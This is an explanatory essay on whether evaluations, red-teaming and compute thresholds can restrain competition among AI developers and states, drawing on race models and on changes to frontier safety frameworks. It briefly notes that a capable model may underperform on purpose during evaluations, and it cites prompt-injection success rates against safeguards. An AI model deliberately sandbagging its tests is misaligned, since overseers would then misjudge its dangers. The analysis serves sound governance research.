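# Can Evaluations, Red-Teaming and Compute Thresholds Restrain an AI Race?

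## The tools, the rivals and the objection

Efforts to govern the most capable AI systems rest largely on three tools: tests of what a model can do, attacks by testers on its safeguards, and legal duties that apply above a set amount of training compute. Companies and governments have built up these tools since about 2023, while AI developers, and the United States and China behind them, have competed to have the strongest models. In a race dynamic, each competitor cuts safety because it fears losing to the others. People who are equally worried about AI disagree on whether the tools can restrain such a race or only improve the conduct of individual firms while it continues.

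### Three tools

A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, such as carry out a network attack or help build a weapon. The cleanest test of whether a model could coach an amateur through making a biological weapon would give one group of amateurs the model and another a search engine and textbooks, then count the successes in each. Nobody can run that experiment. Holden Karnofsky wrote in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) that evaluators can instead use laboratory tasks that imitate the hard steps with a harmless substitute or, far more commonly, written questions in biology and chemistry. A model that fails these easier tests is unlikely to manage the real task, but passing them doesn't show that it can. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used both approaches with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It measured how much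 novices gained from the model and scored the model on LAB-Bench, a public biology benchmark, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of company policies by METR, a nonprofit that works on AI evaluations.

Red-teaming is testing in which people or models try to make a system misbehave or to defeat its safeguards. It examines what a hostile user can get out of a model despite the developer's precautions, whereas an evaluation examines what the model can do at its best. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an update for policymakers on technical safeguards, describes a study in which crowd-sourced participants produced more than 60,000 successful prompt injections, which are inputs designed to get round a model's safeguards. According to developers' own figures, attackers with ten tries still got through about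 half the time in 2025, although the rate had been falling.

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, and a compute threshold is the amount above which duties apply to a model or its developer. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer can estimate that number before training starts, well before the finished model can be tested. But compute is only a proxy for ability, and the relationship between the two changes over time. *Beyond the Threshold*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose designers reached high capability with comparatively little compute, and concludes that changing the threshold will not solve the problem.

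### How a framework joins them

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it tests its strongest models and what it does when they become dangerous. Its core is the if-then commitment, a promise that if a model can do X, the developer will have safeguard Y in place or wait until it does.

Karnofsky's worked example in the Carnegie Endowment paper starts from a "tripwire" capability. Suppose someone has a college education but no deep expertise, and has perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. The model crosses the tripwire if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, say more than one in ten, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may then deploy the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to extract such advice, and may store its weights (the trained parameters, which are all a thief needs to run it) only where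 terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither deploy nor keep the model. Because tests are imprecise, these duties should begin some way short of the tripwire.

In an if-then commitment, evaluations determine whether the "if" condition has been met. Red-teaming helps determine whether the "then" has been fulfilled, because a safeguard counts as sufficient only when a dedicated team has tried and failed to break it. Compute thresholds mostly determine who must take part, and they can also set when the next round of tests is due.

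By December 2025 twelve companies had published a framework. METR found capability thresholds (levels of dangerous ability that trigger safeguards) in nine of them, conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. OpenAI's framework has two levels. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Companies have used this mechanism at least once. In 2024 Karnofsky wrote that the best models were probably not near his tripwire. Bengio and colleagues report that by late 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each added protections to new models because they could not rule out through their own testing that the models might help someone create a biological weapon.

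### Two races, four routes

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts scored risks and could revise their scores after reading one another's comments. The study defines competitive dynamics as a contest among "AI developers or state-like actors". This definition combines two kinds of contest that differ in whether anyone has authority over the competitors, which is the difference that matters most for policy.

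A government has authority over all the developers in its jurisdiction. If safety testing takes each firm three months, a law can require all of them to do it, so that none loses its place. States have no common legislature, so a government that slows its own developers must either persuade its rival to do the same, and find a way to check, or accept whatever the rival does in the meantime. One participant in the study thought government could get competing developers to share information about incidents; another was "less certain about the situation at the international level".

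A rival state, which in most of this literature means China as seen from the United States, can gain capability in four ways:

1. It can build its own models, with its own researchers and whatever chips it can make or buy.
2. It can copy, by distillation: its developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger foreign one and so acquire part of that model's ability.
3. It can steal the weights of a foreign model and run it without restrictions.
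4. It can simply use foreign models, through an ordinary account or by downloading an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone may take, run and modify.

Domestic rules cannot directly control the first route. The other three pass through the leading country's own systems, so the rules can partly restrict them. Monitoring accounts hinders copying, guarding weights hinders theft, and not publishing a model's parameters keeps them off download sites. Eleven of the twelve frameworks that METR compared cover weight security, but the speaker in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, a talk that the research organisation FAR.AI published, notes a debate over whether a company can keep out a determined state at all, and for how long. Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by less than a year in late 2025.

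### The objection

The case against relying on these tools in a race rests on four claims. No single author makes all four in this form, and some of the best statements of them come from people who helped design the tools.

1. The tools bind only those who accept them or fall under the law. Twenty companies had promised by the end of 2025 to write a framework and twelve had published one, on METR's count; no Chinese developer was among the twelve. Karnofsky granted in 2024 that voluntary promises would not stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and that patchy enforcement could put the responsible ones at a disadvantage. He also expected any given capability to become cheaper over time, which brings in more developers and makes full coverage less likely.

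2. They measure a model and not the strategic situation. How dangerous it is to release or withhold a system depends partly on how close the rivals are and what they would do next, and no test of the system can reveal either. Anthropic has made this argument about itself. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research centre on AI governance, gives the company's main reason for rewriting its framework in February 2026: catastrophic risk depends on what all frontier developers do, so a firm that slows down alone may only hand the lead to someone less careful.

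3. They set no limit on speed. A developer whose safeguards are ready may advance as fast as it likes, and a compute threshold adds duties to a large training run without capping its size. *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues for putting if-then commitments into a treaty between the most powerful nations, and a critic's retort to it states the complaint bluntly: "So race to the brink and hope you can actually stop". The claim needs a qualification, since eight of the twelve frameworks do contain conditions for halting development. That is a brake, though one that works at a given level of danger and leaves the pace up to that level free.

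4. Pressure from rivals weakens them from within. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve documents against 65 criteria and tracked two that changed during the work. In February 2025 xAI committed itself to having outside red teams test its safeguards; by August its text said only that it "may" give such teams unredacted versions of its publications. Several frameworks measure a model's risk against what competitors already offer, so that one firm's lower standard lowers the baseline for the rest. Anthropic has since dropped its promise to pause alone. GovAI adds a subtler mechanism: when crossing a threshold brings very costly safeguards, the developer has a reason not to find that its model has crossed it.

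For the fourth claim, there is good evidence that the weakening happened but less evidence of its cause. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company may shorten its public text while making its practice stricter, or may have learned that an early promise was badly written. Unless the company publishes its reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether it is adapting its commitments or retreating from them.

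### The replies

Defenders answer first that the tools change incentives. If a company may release a powerful model only with strong safeguards, companies have a reason to compete on safeguards, a dynamic Karnofsky calls a "race to the top". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) offers the pharmaceutical industry as a precedent. Drug makers compete fiercely on time to market but rarely race to the bottom on safety, because a firm that cuts corners faces rejection by the regulator, enormous liability and the loss of its customers' trust. The precedent is encouraging for developers under one government but offers little guidance on relations between states. *The AI Risk Spectrum* also acknowledges that AI so far lacks these stabilising mechanisms.

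A second reply is that the tools spread good practice. When one company commits itself to a measure, its competitors can no longer call it impractical. Companies could improve considerably by copying one another. Stelling and colleagues gave the median framework 18 per cent and the best, Anthropic's, 34 per cent, but a company that adopted the strongest existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent. Voluntary commitments can also become law. Karnofsky saw them as prototypes for regulation, and California's Senate Bill 53 now obliges large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. But most frameworks commit companies to little, so their growing number is weak evidence of growing restraint.

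The third reply, that the tools buy time, conflates time for safety work with a developer's lead, the interval by which its best models are ahead of the next competitor's. A developer that holds back a model until its safeguards are ready gains time for safety work but loses some of its lead. Securing its weights against theft may preserve the lead without slowing the developer at all. Karnofsky considers both in his paper, since he wanted commitments to push security to the point of resisting foreign intelligence services. As for the lead lost by holding models back, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would affect the race by perhaps one or two per cent, though the figure depends on which demands one counts.

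The last reply is that the tools supply the measurements an agreement would need. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that evaluations of another country's systems could build trust that all parties are keeping a promise to move slowly, and that such tests track progress in capability more directly than compute does. It also treats verification, or checking that another party is keeping its word, as a problem in its own right, because each side must know that the other's evaluations were honest. This reply concedes much of the objection, since it treats the tools as aids to a bargain between rivals and leaves open whether they will make one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes a similar concession from the scientists' side, allowing that better technical tools may not be the main bottleneck in managing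 the risks.

### Critics who start elsewhere

Two groups of critics accept neither side's account of what is wrong.

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West (2025) of the AI Now Institute blame talk of a race for weakening safety standards. They describe an older kind of safety engineering in which a society decides through its institutions how much risk it will bear, and engineers then show that a particular system, in a particular use, stays within that limit. Chauncey Starr, who pioneered this kind of analysis in the middle of the nuclear arms race, proposed an upper bound for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. AI companies have no comparable number. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that the companies cite a race with China to justify setting the tolerable risk themselves, and that they substitute general tests of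 capability for evidence about a specific use. The AI field also borrowed the term "red-teaming" from cybersecurity, where it means staging an attack to see whether an organisation detects and repels it, but now uses it to mean probing a model for harmful outputs.

Khlaaf and Myers West's argument concerns military and other safety-critical uses, and it applies less surely to the release of a chatbot. It has some support in official language. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) quotes a NATO plan that aims to "win the technology adoption race" and accepts "some acquisition and procedural risks" to do so. If Khlaaf and Myers West are right, a framework that makes allowance for rivals has already lost part of its purpose.

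The other group holds that the frameworks would be inadequate even if developers had no rivals. Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five of them in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025), part of a series that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) publishes but whose views are the authors' own. They argue mainly that an evaluation gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. A better prompt or further training may bring out more, and a capable model may underperform on purpose, yet the frameworks treat a low score as grounds to proceed. OpenAI's framework of December 2023, since replaced, called for new evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. They object that the company could not know that a 1.5-fold increase would never cross a dangerous line. Nor does any of the five frameworks estimate the total risk its developer is running.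 Collman and his co-authors do think that competition makes these gaps worse. But the tests would miss just as much if a treaty ended the race, so a tool's failure in a particular case does not by itself show that rivals caused it.

### What to look for in a case

Four questions separate these positions when a developer or a government actually uses one of the tools.

Who was bound? The answer should name the developers and states that had to comply, and those that remained free to ignore the measure.

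Evidence that a tool works has to show what the tool changed. A delay is not evidence if the company would have delayed anyway because it lacked chips or its product was not ready. A threshold that moved when a model reached it is not evidence either.

Rivals may have matched the restraint, ignored it or used the time to catch up. A rival state may have used any of the four routes to do so.

The value of any time gained depends on how long it is and what it is used for. A two-week delay to one training run is worth a very different amount from six months in which defenders repair their software, or a year added to a national lead. The extra year may even make everyone else less safe if the leader uses it to go faster.

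## What models of a technology race predict

Researchers can use game theory to test the claim that rivalry makes careful developers careless, because it requires them to write down what each competitor gains from every combination of choices. The resulting model can show which assumptions the claim depends on, and whether a fine, a published test or a better safeguard would change the result if those assumptions hold. It cannot establish how a particular company or government will behave.

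### Two developers and a fine

Suppose two developers, A and B, must each choose to be careful or fast. The payoffs below are invented, and A's comes first in each cell.

| | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| **A fast** | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

If B is careful, A gets 8 by going fast and 6 by being careful. If B goes fast, A gets 3 by going fast and 1 by being careful. Going fast is therefore better for A whatever B does, and B faces the same payoffs. So both go fast and get 3 each, though both would prefer the 6 they would each get if both were careful. This happens even though neither has misjudged the danger.

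Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, analyse competition between AI companies as this kind of problem. They use p for the probability that one developer assigns to the other being careful. In the game above, being careful is worth 6p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 5p, and going fast is worth 8p + 3(1 − p), or 3 + 5p. Going fast is worth 2 more whatever p is, so no amount of trust would help here. Askell and colleagues identify five conditions that favour cooperation, each of which changes a term in this comparison: developers trust each other (a high p), gain a lot if both are careful (the 6), lose little by being careful alone (the 1), gain little by going fast alone (the 8) and expect a bad outcome if both go fast (the 3).

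A law can change the last two terms. If a government fines developers 3 for racing, the payoff falls to 5 for racing alone and to 0 for racing together. Both developers then choose to be careful, because each gets 6 rather than 5 if the other is careful, and 1 rather than 0 if the other races. Liability and customers' refusal to pay for unsafe products work the same way.

If the fine applies only to A, B still races, because it prefers 8 to 6 and 3 to 1. A then gets 1 if it is careful and 0 if it races, so it stays careful and ends up with 1 to B's 8. With no fine, A would have got 3. In this game, any fine large enough to stop a race between two firms under one government, which means any fine above 2, also makes a firm that is covered concede to a rival that isn't. With a fine below 2, A races anyway and pays it.

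Evidence of danger works differently. Suppose there is no fine, but both developers learn that a race threatens them as well as everyone else, so that racing alone is worth only 5 and joint racing only 2.

| | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **A fast** | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

A now prefers to be careful if B is careful, 6 against 5, but still prefers to race if B races, 2 against 1. It is stable for both to be careful or for both to race, and which happens depends on what each expects the other to do. Being careful is worth 1 + 5p to A, as before, and racing is worth 2 + 3p, so A does better by being careful when p, the chance that B is careful, exceeds one half. Unlike in the original game, enough trust in B is now sufficient reason for A to be careful. Verification can supply that trust without a common government to fine them.

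But the evidence has to persuade both A and B. If A accepts it and B still believes the payoffs in the original table, B races whatever A does, and A races in response. If only American laboratories believed in the danger, the race would continue as before.

### What rivals learn about each other

Capability evaluations could provide this kind of evidence, and so restrain a race without binding anyone. But a test that shows how dangerous a model is may also show how capable it is, and therefore who is ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that knowing who is ahead can make a race more dangerous.

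"Racing to the Precipice" models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's project then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad to it as a disaster. When µ is large, capability affects who wins much more than skimping on safety does.

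Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader's advantage over the runner-up is Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can draw level only by cutting its own safety to s − Δ, which would also be its project's probability of success. If it stands aside, its expected payoff is (1 − e) × s, where e is the level of enmity. Standing aside is at least as good when e × s is no more than Δ, so the leader can choose safety of at most Δ/e without giving the runner-up a reason to compete. At full enmity (e = 1), a leader who is 0.2 ahead chooses safety of 0.2, and the probability of disaster is 80%. If enmity is half as high, the same lead allows safety of 0.4.

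Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that don't know even that. Setting µ = 2 in their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full enmity | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, half enmity | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, full enmity | 60% | 67% | 67% |

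Enmity between teams always makes the race more dangerous, and adding teams usually does. The effect of information is less obvious. If teams know only their own capabilities, only weak teams gamble, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. If teams also know each other's capabilities, even a strong winner gambles whenever a rival is close behind. This is also why adding teams makes the race safer when capabilities are private and skill matters a great deal, since a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

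Published evaluations and benchmark scores provide the knowledge of rivals' capabilities that separates the third column from the second. This knowledge can raise the risk, but the effect is limited. Developers already know a good deal about their own models, so the first column isn't a realistic option, and moving from the second to the third raises the risk from 33 to 42 per cent in one row and barely changes it in another. The effect can also reverse. With two teams, and enmity and µ both at one half, the formulas give a risk of 78 per cent when capabilities are private and 67 per cent when they are public. Competitors can also try out each other's released products, so keeping a score secret hides less than the model assumes. The model is still a reason to take some care over the form of publication, because rivals can learn how close they are from a ranked table of scores, whereas a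 finding that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold informs them about the hazard.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, question the assumption that the best score always wins. They keep most of the model but add luck, using a parameter m that they call decisiveness. At m = 0 a small lead makes no difference to who wins, and as m grows without limit the game becomes Armstrong's. Learning about rivals makes states compete less if they are far apart but cut safety sharply if they are close. The second effect dominates only in decisive races. In the paper's simulation, public information becomes the more dangerous condition at about m = 6. At that value, a state that scores 0.1 above its rival wins about 65 per cent of the time, and one that scores 0.5 above wins about 95 per cent.

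Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with cases from the Cold War. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The United States Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. Credible public missile counts might have prevented that build-up. Sputnik, by contrast, publicly showed how close the two rivals were and set off the space race. The paper gives one case for each combination of large or small gap and public or private knowledge, so the cases illustrate the theory but don't test it.

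Nobody has measured how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness, m, to be high where a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, which describes successive generations of language models fairly well, and they expect it to rise as a project nears completion. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ran from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing their results. Once the required amount was known, the United States spent heavily and pressed ahead despite doubts about safety. If AI follows that course, publishing relative capability will do more harm late in the race than it did early on. Exaggerated claims of imminent success could do the same harm sooner, because states cut corners based on how decisive they believe the race is.

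A variation on the model in which the loser's tests can also cause a disaster fits AI better than the original, because AI developers all train and test powerful systems whether or not they end up in front. In this variation, each state gets less of the benefit of its own precautions and so takes fewer of them.

### Safer technology, riskier choices

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that better safeguards do not necessarily help. It models two states that compete to deploy a dangerous technology and learn as time passes. In each period, a state may wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A disaster harms both states, and each would rather lose the race than suffer one.

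An example with made-up numbers shows how making a technology safer can increase the overall risk. Suppose the powerful version has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster and the weaker one 5 per cent. Both states judge the powerful version too risky and deploy the weaker one, for a combined risk of about 10 per cent. Researchers then halve the powerful version's risk to 15 per cent. Both states now think it worth using, and the combined risk rises to about 28 per cent. The two states are better off than they were at the start only if the powerful version's risk falls below 5 per cent.

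This is risk compensation, the same effect that may lead a driver with better brakes to drive faster. Stafford and his co-authors still find that once states are using the most powerful versions of the technology anyway, every further safety improvement reduces the danger. Bitter rivals reach that point sooner than mild ones because they are willing to take the risk from the start. Safety research is therefore more likely to reduce the danger between enemies than between states that might otherwise have held back.

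This effect matters for red-teaming and frontier safety frameworks. Under an if-then commitment, a developer with a better safeguard releases a model that it would otherwise have delayed. Whether total risk rises depends on the standard the safeguard must meet. Karnofsky's condition is that a determined user would reliably fail to extract the dangerous advice. A release that meets this condition can add only a little risk. A framework that requires only that a model not add much to the risk from competitors' models sets no such limit.

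*Safety Not Guaranteed* also contradicts the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the danger is greatest when two teams are level. Stafford and his co-authors find that between bitter rivals, a laggard with a usable technology may be more dangerous than an equal, because its only chance is to deploy early. If it catches up, it can get the same performance at less risk, and it becomes more cautious. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose once, while Stafford's states can wait and learn, and waiting is worth more to a state that still has a fair chance of winning.

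Some experimental evidence supports the prediction that laggards take more risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe move advanced a player one step at a cost, while an unsafe move advanced the player one and a half steps but raised that player's chance of a setback. The race ended after a hidden number of rounds, and the player in front took a prize. Falling behind made people more likely to choose unsafe moves. The researchers had also expected the level of risk in the game to affect people's choices, but the data didn't support that.

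The missing effect of risk casts doubt on the second table above, which assumed that evidence of danger would change what the players want. The doubt is slight because an unsafe player in this experiment endangered only itself, and participants in a laboratory game aren't running a company. A follow-up, *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), gave the same game to language models and extended it to more than two companies. The models settled into more extreme policies than people did, so it's doubtful that they can replace human players in this kind of research.

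### Rivals who can watch and respond

Real developers choose repeatedly, and repetition can keep them careful where trust in a single round could not. Suppose the developers in the first table, which has no fine, each promise to be careful for as long as the other is, and to race for good after any breach. A developer that breaks the promise gets 8 once and 3 in every later round, instead of 6 each time. It does at least as well by keeping the promise if the chance of another round is at least 40 per cent.

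The threat of retaliation works only if the other side can detect cheating. If the cheating stays hidden for one extra round, the cheater gets the payoff of 8 twice, and the chance of a further round must be at least 63 per cent for cooperation to hold. The threat also works badly if one side expects to win outright and end the game. Askell and colleagues make this point about very rapid progress, which would make a repeated game more like a single round.

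Fudenberg and Koh (2026) develop the idea more fully in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, slower than full speed. Once the leading firm's capability passes what that knowledge covers, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits, and the risk can grow as the gap widens. Fudenberg and Koh ask when firms that care only about profit will choose pacing, which means advancing capability at the same rate as safety knowledge.

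The answer depends on how an overall hazard rate compares with two cutoffs. These are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, where g is the speed of safety progress, α is the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β is the rate at which it shrinks with its rival's. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, g = ½, α = 2 and β = 1, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. When the hazard rate is below 0.5, two firms level with each other and with safety will not keep pacing. When it is above 1, pacing is stable, and it no longer makes sense for a firm to race at all times even if its rival does. Between the cutoffs, racing and pacing are each self-sustaining, much as in the second table.

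A small change in expectations matters most in the middle range. At a hazard of 0.9, if the rival never stops racing, a firm with a slight lead earns 0.3396 per unit of its current profit by slowing down, about 1.5 per cent less than the 0.3448 it earns by racing. If the rival will stop racing after catching up, slowing down is the better choice.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier in Fudenberg and Koh's model because it raises the line below which there is no danger, so a firm that stays under the line gives up less speed. This doesn't contradict the risk compensation in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, where research makes a given gamble less dangerous and states therefore take it more often. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, racing remains possible even when safety research is very fast. Firms also can't put off pacing indefinitely, because once safety lags too far behind, the leader prefers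 to keep racing. Waiting for safety to catch up would sacrifice too much growth, and the danger would continue in the meantime.

Fudenberg and Koh also reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Armstrong about information. They assume that firms can hide a new AI model for a fixed time before deploying it. A longer delay lets a cheating firm build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Pacing survives any delay if the hazard is high enough, and fails even without a delay if the hazard is low. In part of the range between, it survives only if the delay is short.

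In Armstrong's model, teams choose once and can't respond to each other later, so knowing a rival's strength only tells them how hard to compete. In Fudenberg and Koh's, firms can respond to what they observe, which gives each a reason to keep its word. Publishing relative capability is therefore most dangerous when rivals have no agreement and expect the race to end soon, while secrecy is the greater danger when they are trying to hold each other to a slower pace. In that case, they need to know about the models a developer is still building, which tests of released products can't reveal.

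### Unequal leads, politics and copying

Most of these models start with rivals that are alike, or that differ only by chance. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) starts with one state ahead of another, and each chooses between racing and a moratorium on superintelligence. The chance of winning depends on the size of the lead and on how uncertain the technology is. Racing lowers a state's safety from 1 to 0.85 but raises its chance of beating a rival that pauses. Under the model's formula, that chance rises for evenly matched states from 50 to 73 per cent when uncertainty is low (0.15 on the model's scale), but only to 57 per cent when it is higher (0.5). Speed helps less when luck matters more, as Emery-Xu and colleagues also found. The paper argues that in that case self-interest alone could lead countries to a moratorium. This result depends heavily on how much worse it is to come second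 than first, which the modeller has to assume.

Internal politics hardly appears in these models. Each state or company is a single actor with fixed aims, so there is no safety team arguing with a sales team and no election halfway through the race. Askell and colleagues assume that companies care only about profit, though they say they don't believe it and warn that the assumption can be self-fulfilling. Emery-Xu and colleagues go a little further by allowing that democracies may mind a disaster more than autocracies do. In that version, a democracy is less careful against an autocracy than against another democracy, because it responds to the autocracy's corner-cutting.

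For AI, the most important thing these models leave out is copying. Emery-Xu and colleagues fix each state's capability at the start and exclude espionage, though they note that spying probably sped up the Soviet bomb by a year or two. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the follower catches up only through its own work. Neither model includes distillation, stolen weights or open-weight downloads.

In the worked game, copying would reduce the payoff of 8 that a developer gets by racing alone, because the follower would close part of the gap. It could also raise the payoff of 1 that a careful leader gets, because a leader that slows down gives the follower less to copy. Both changes favour restraint. But copying also gives dangerous capability to developers who may have weaker safeguards, or none, without their having to pay for the research.

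A leader can also share knowledge on purpose. In *The IAEA Solution*, a model named after the nuclear watchdog, the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can hold without outside enforcement because each side loses something by breaking it. When the rewards of being ahead are high, whether it holds depends on how far ahead the leader is.

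## Anthropic's pause promise and the rival clauses in company frameworks

In the payoff tables above, a developer that is careful while its rival races ends up worst off. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to accept that position if necessary. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first frontier safety framework, committed it to stop training or releasing stronger models whenever its safeguards weren't ready for them. Anthropic withdrew the promise on 24 February 2026, before it had ever had to pause, mainly because of what other developers might do.

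### The promise and its exceptions

The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covered Anthropic's early models. Anthropic intended the stricter ASL-3 for models that could significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a chemical or biological weapon. It left higher levels largely undefined and planned to specify them as its models came closer. Anthropic would pause if its ability to build models exceeded its ability to protect them. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without measures that keep the risk acceptable.

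The commitment always had an exception, and GovAI traces how it grew. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent and AI would help to stop it. The exception in the second version, of October 2024, had much weaker conditions. If another developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, on the grounds that this would then add little to the danger. It would have to acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

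Anthropic also made less conspicuous cuts to the policy, which are listed in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). In October 2024 it dropped a commitment to protect ASL-2 models against distillation. In May 2025 it removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. These changes weakened its commitments to guard against copying and theft, two of the ways a rival state can catch up. Anthropic explained that the ASL-2 models had no dangerous abilities worth copying and that few employees could have carried out a theft. These explanations are reasonable as far as they go, but the second change still looks convenient because Anthropic made it in the same month it put ASL-3 into force and had to meet the standard.

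### What version 3.0 put in its place

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry. The two nearly match at the lowest threshold, which covers models that could help amateurs make known chemical or biological weapons. For these models, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, including classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, and it expects to meet its own recommendation.

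Anthropic's recommendations for all developers and its promises for itself diverge as models become more capable. For models that could help expert teams create new weapons, it recommends that developers hold off even well-resourced attackers. This would probably require Security Level 4 on a scale devised by the research organisation RAND, which should protect a model's weights from theft by most states. Acting alone, Anthropic promises only to extend ASL-3-strength protections to more kinds of use and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats. For models that could automate AI research, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that nobody, including the developer's own chief executive and users backed by leading states, could use them to cause a catastrophe. Acting alone at that stage, it plans to do exploratory security research, keep complete logs of its critical development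 work, test its models' behaviour systematically, and have a red team that finds more weaknesses than outside bounty hunters do.

Anthropic pairs this with two new kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals that Anthropic will grade itself on but doesn't treat as hard commitments. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, gives the company's view of the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify that risk. If Anthropic believes the industry as a whole is imposing a high risk, and goes ahead partly because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with theirs. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, must approve the decision.

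Anthropic still promises to delay development and release in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model that it has built or is about to build. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a "significant lead". It doesn't say how long a lead must be to count as significant, so a company three months ahead could wait less than three months. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety. It will then wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

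Neither promise applies when a careless competitor is close behind, which is the situation the race models describe. Nor does either apply when Anthropic can't tell what its competitors are doing, which it expects to happen often. Under the 2024 text, the pause promise still held when Anthropic was unsure about its rivals, because it needed a reason to lower its safeguards. Version 3.0 lets it proceed in that case. GovAI similarly notes that the old policy started from strong safeguards and let Anthropic weaken them, while the new one starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if other companies do the same or Anthropic has a clear lead.

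"Highly capable" also sets a high threshold. Version 3.0 defined it as a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Under version 3.4, either of two findings would count: that Anthropic's models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at a cost within a factor of five, or that progress had doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. Anthropic gives the example of a field whose effective scale normally grows ninefold in a year. At twice the rate, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9). Anthropic specified in July 2026 that an unchanged pace does not count, even if it would have fallen without AI. If human researchers' contribution halved and AI made up the difference, the company would depend on AI for half its progress without meeting the doubling test.

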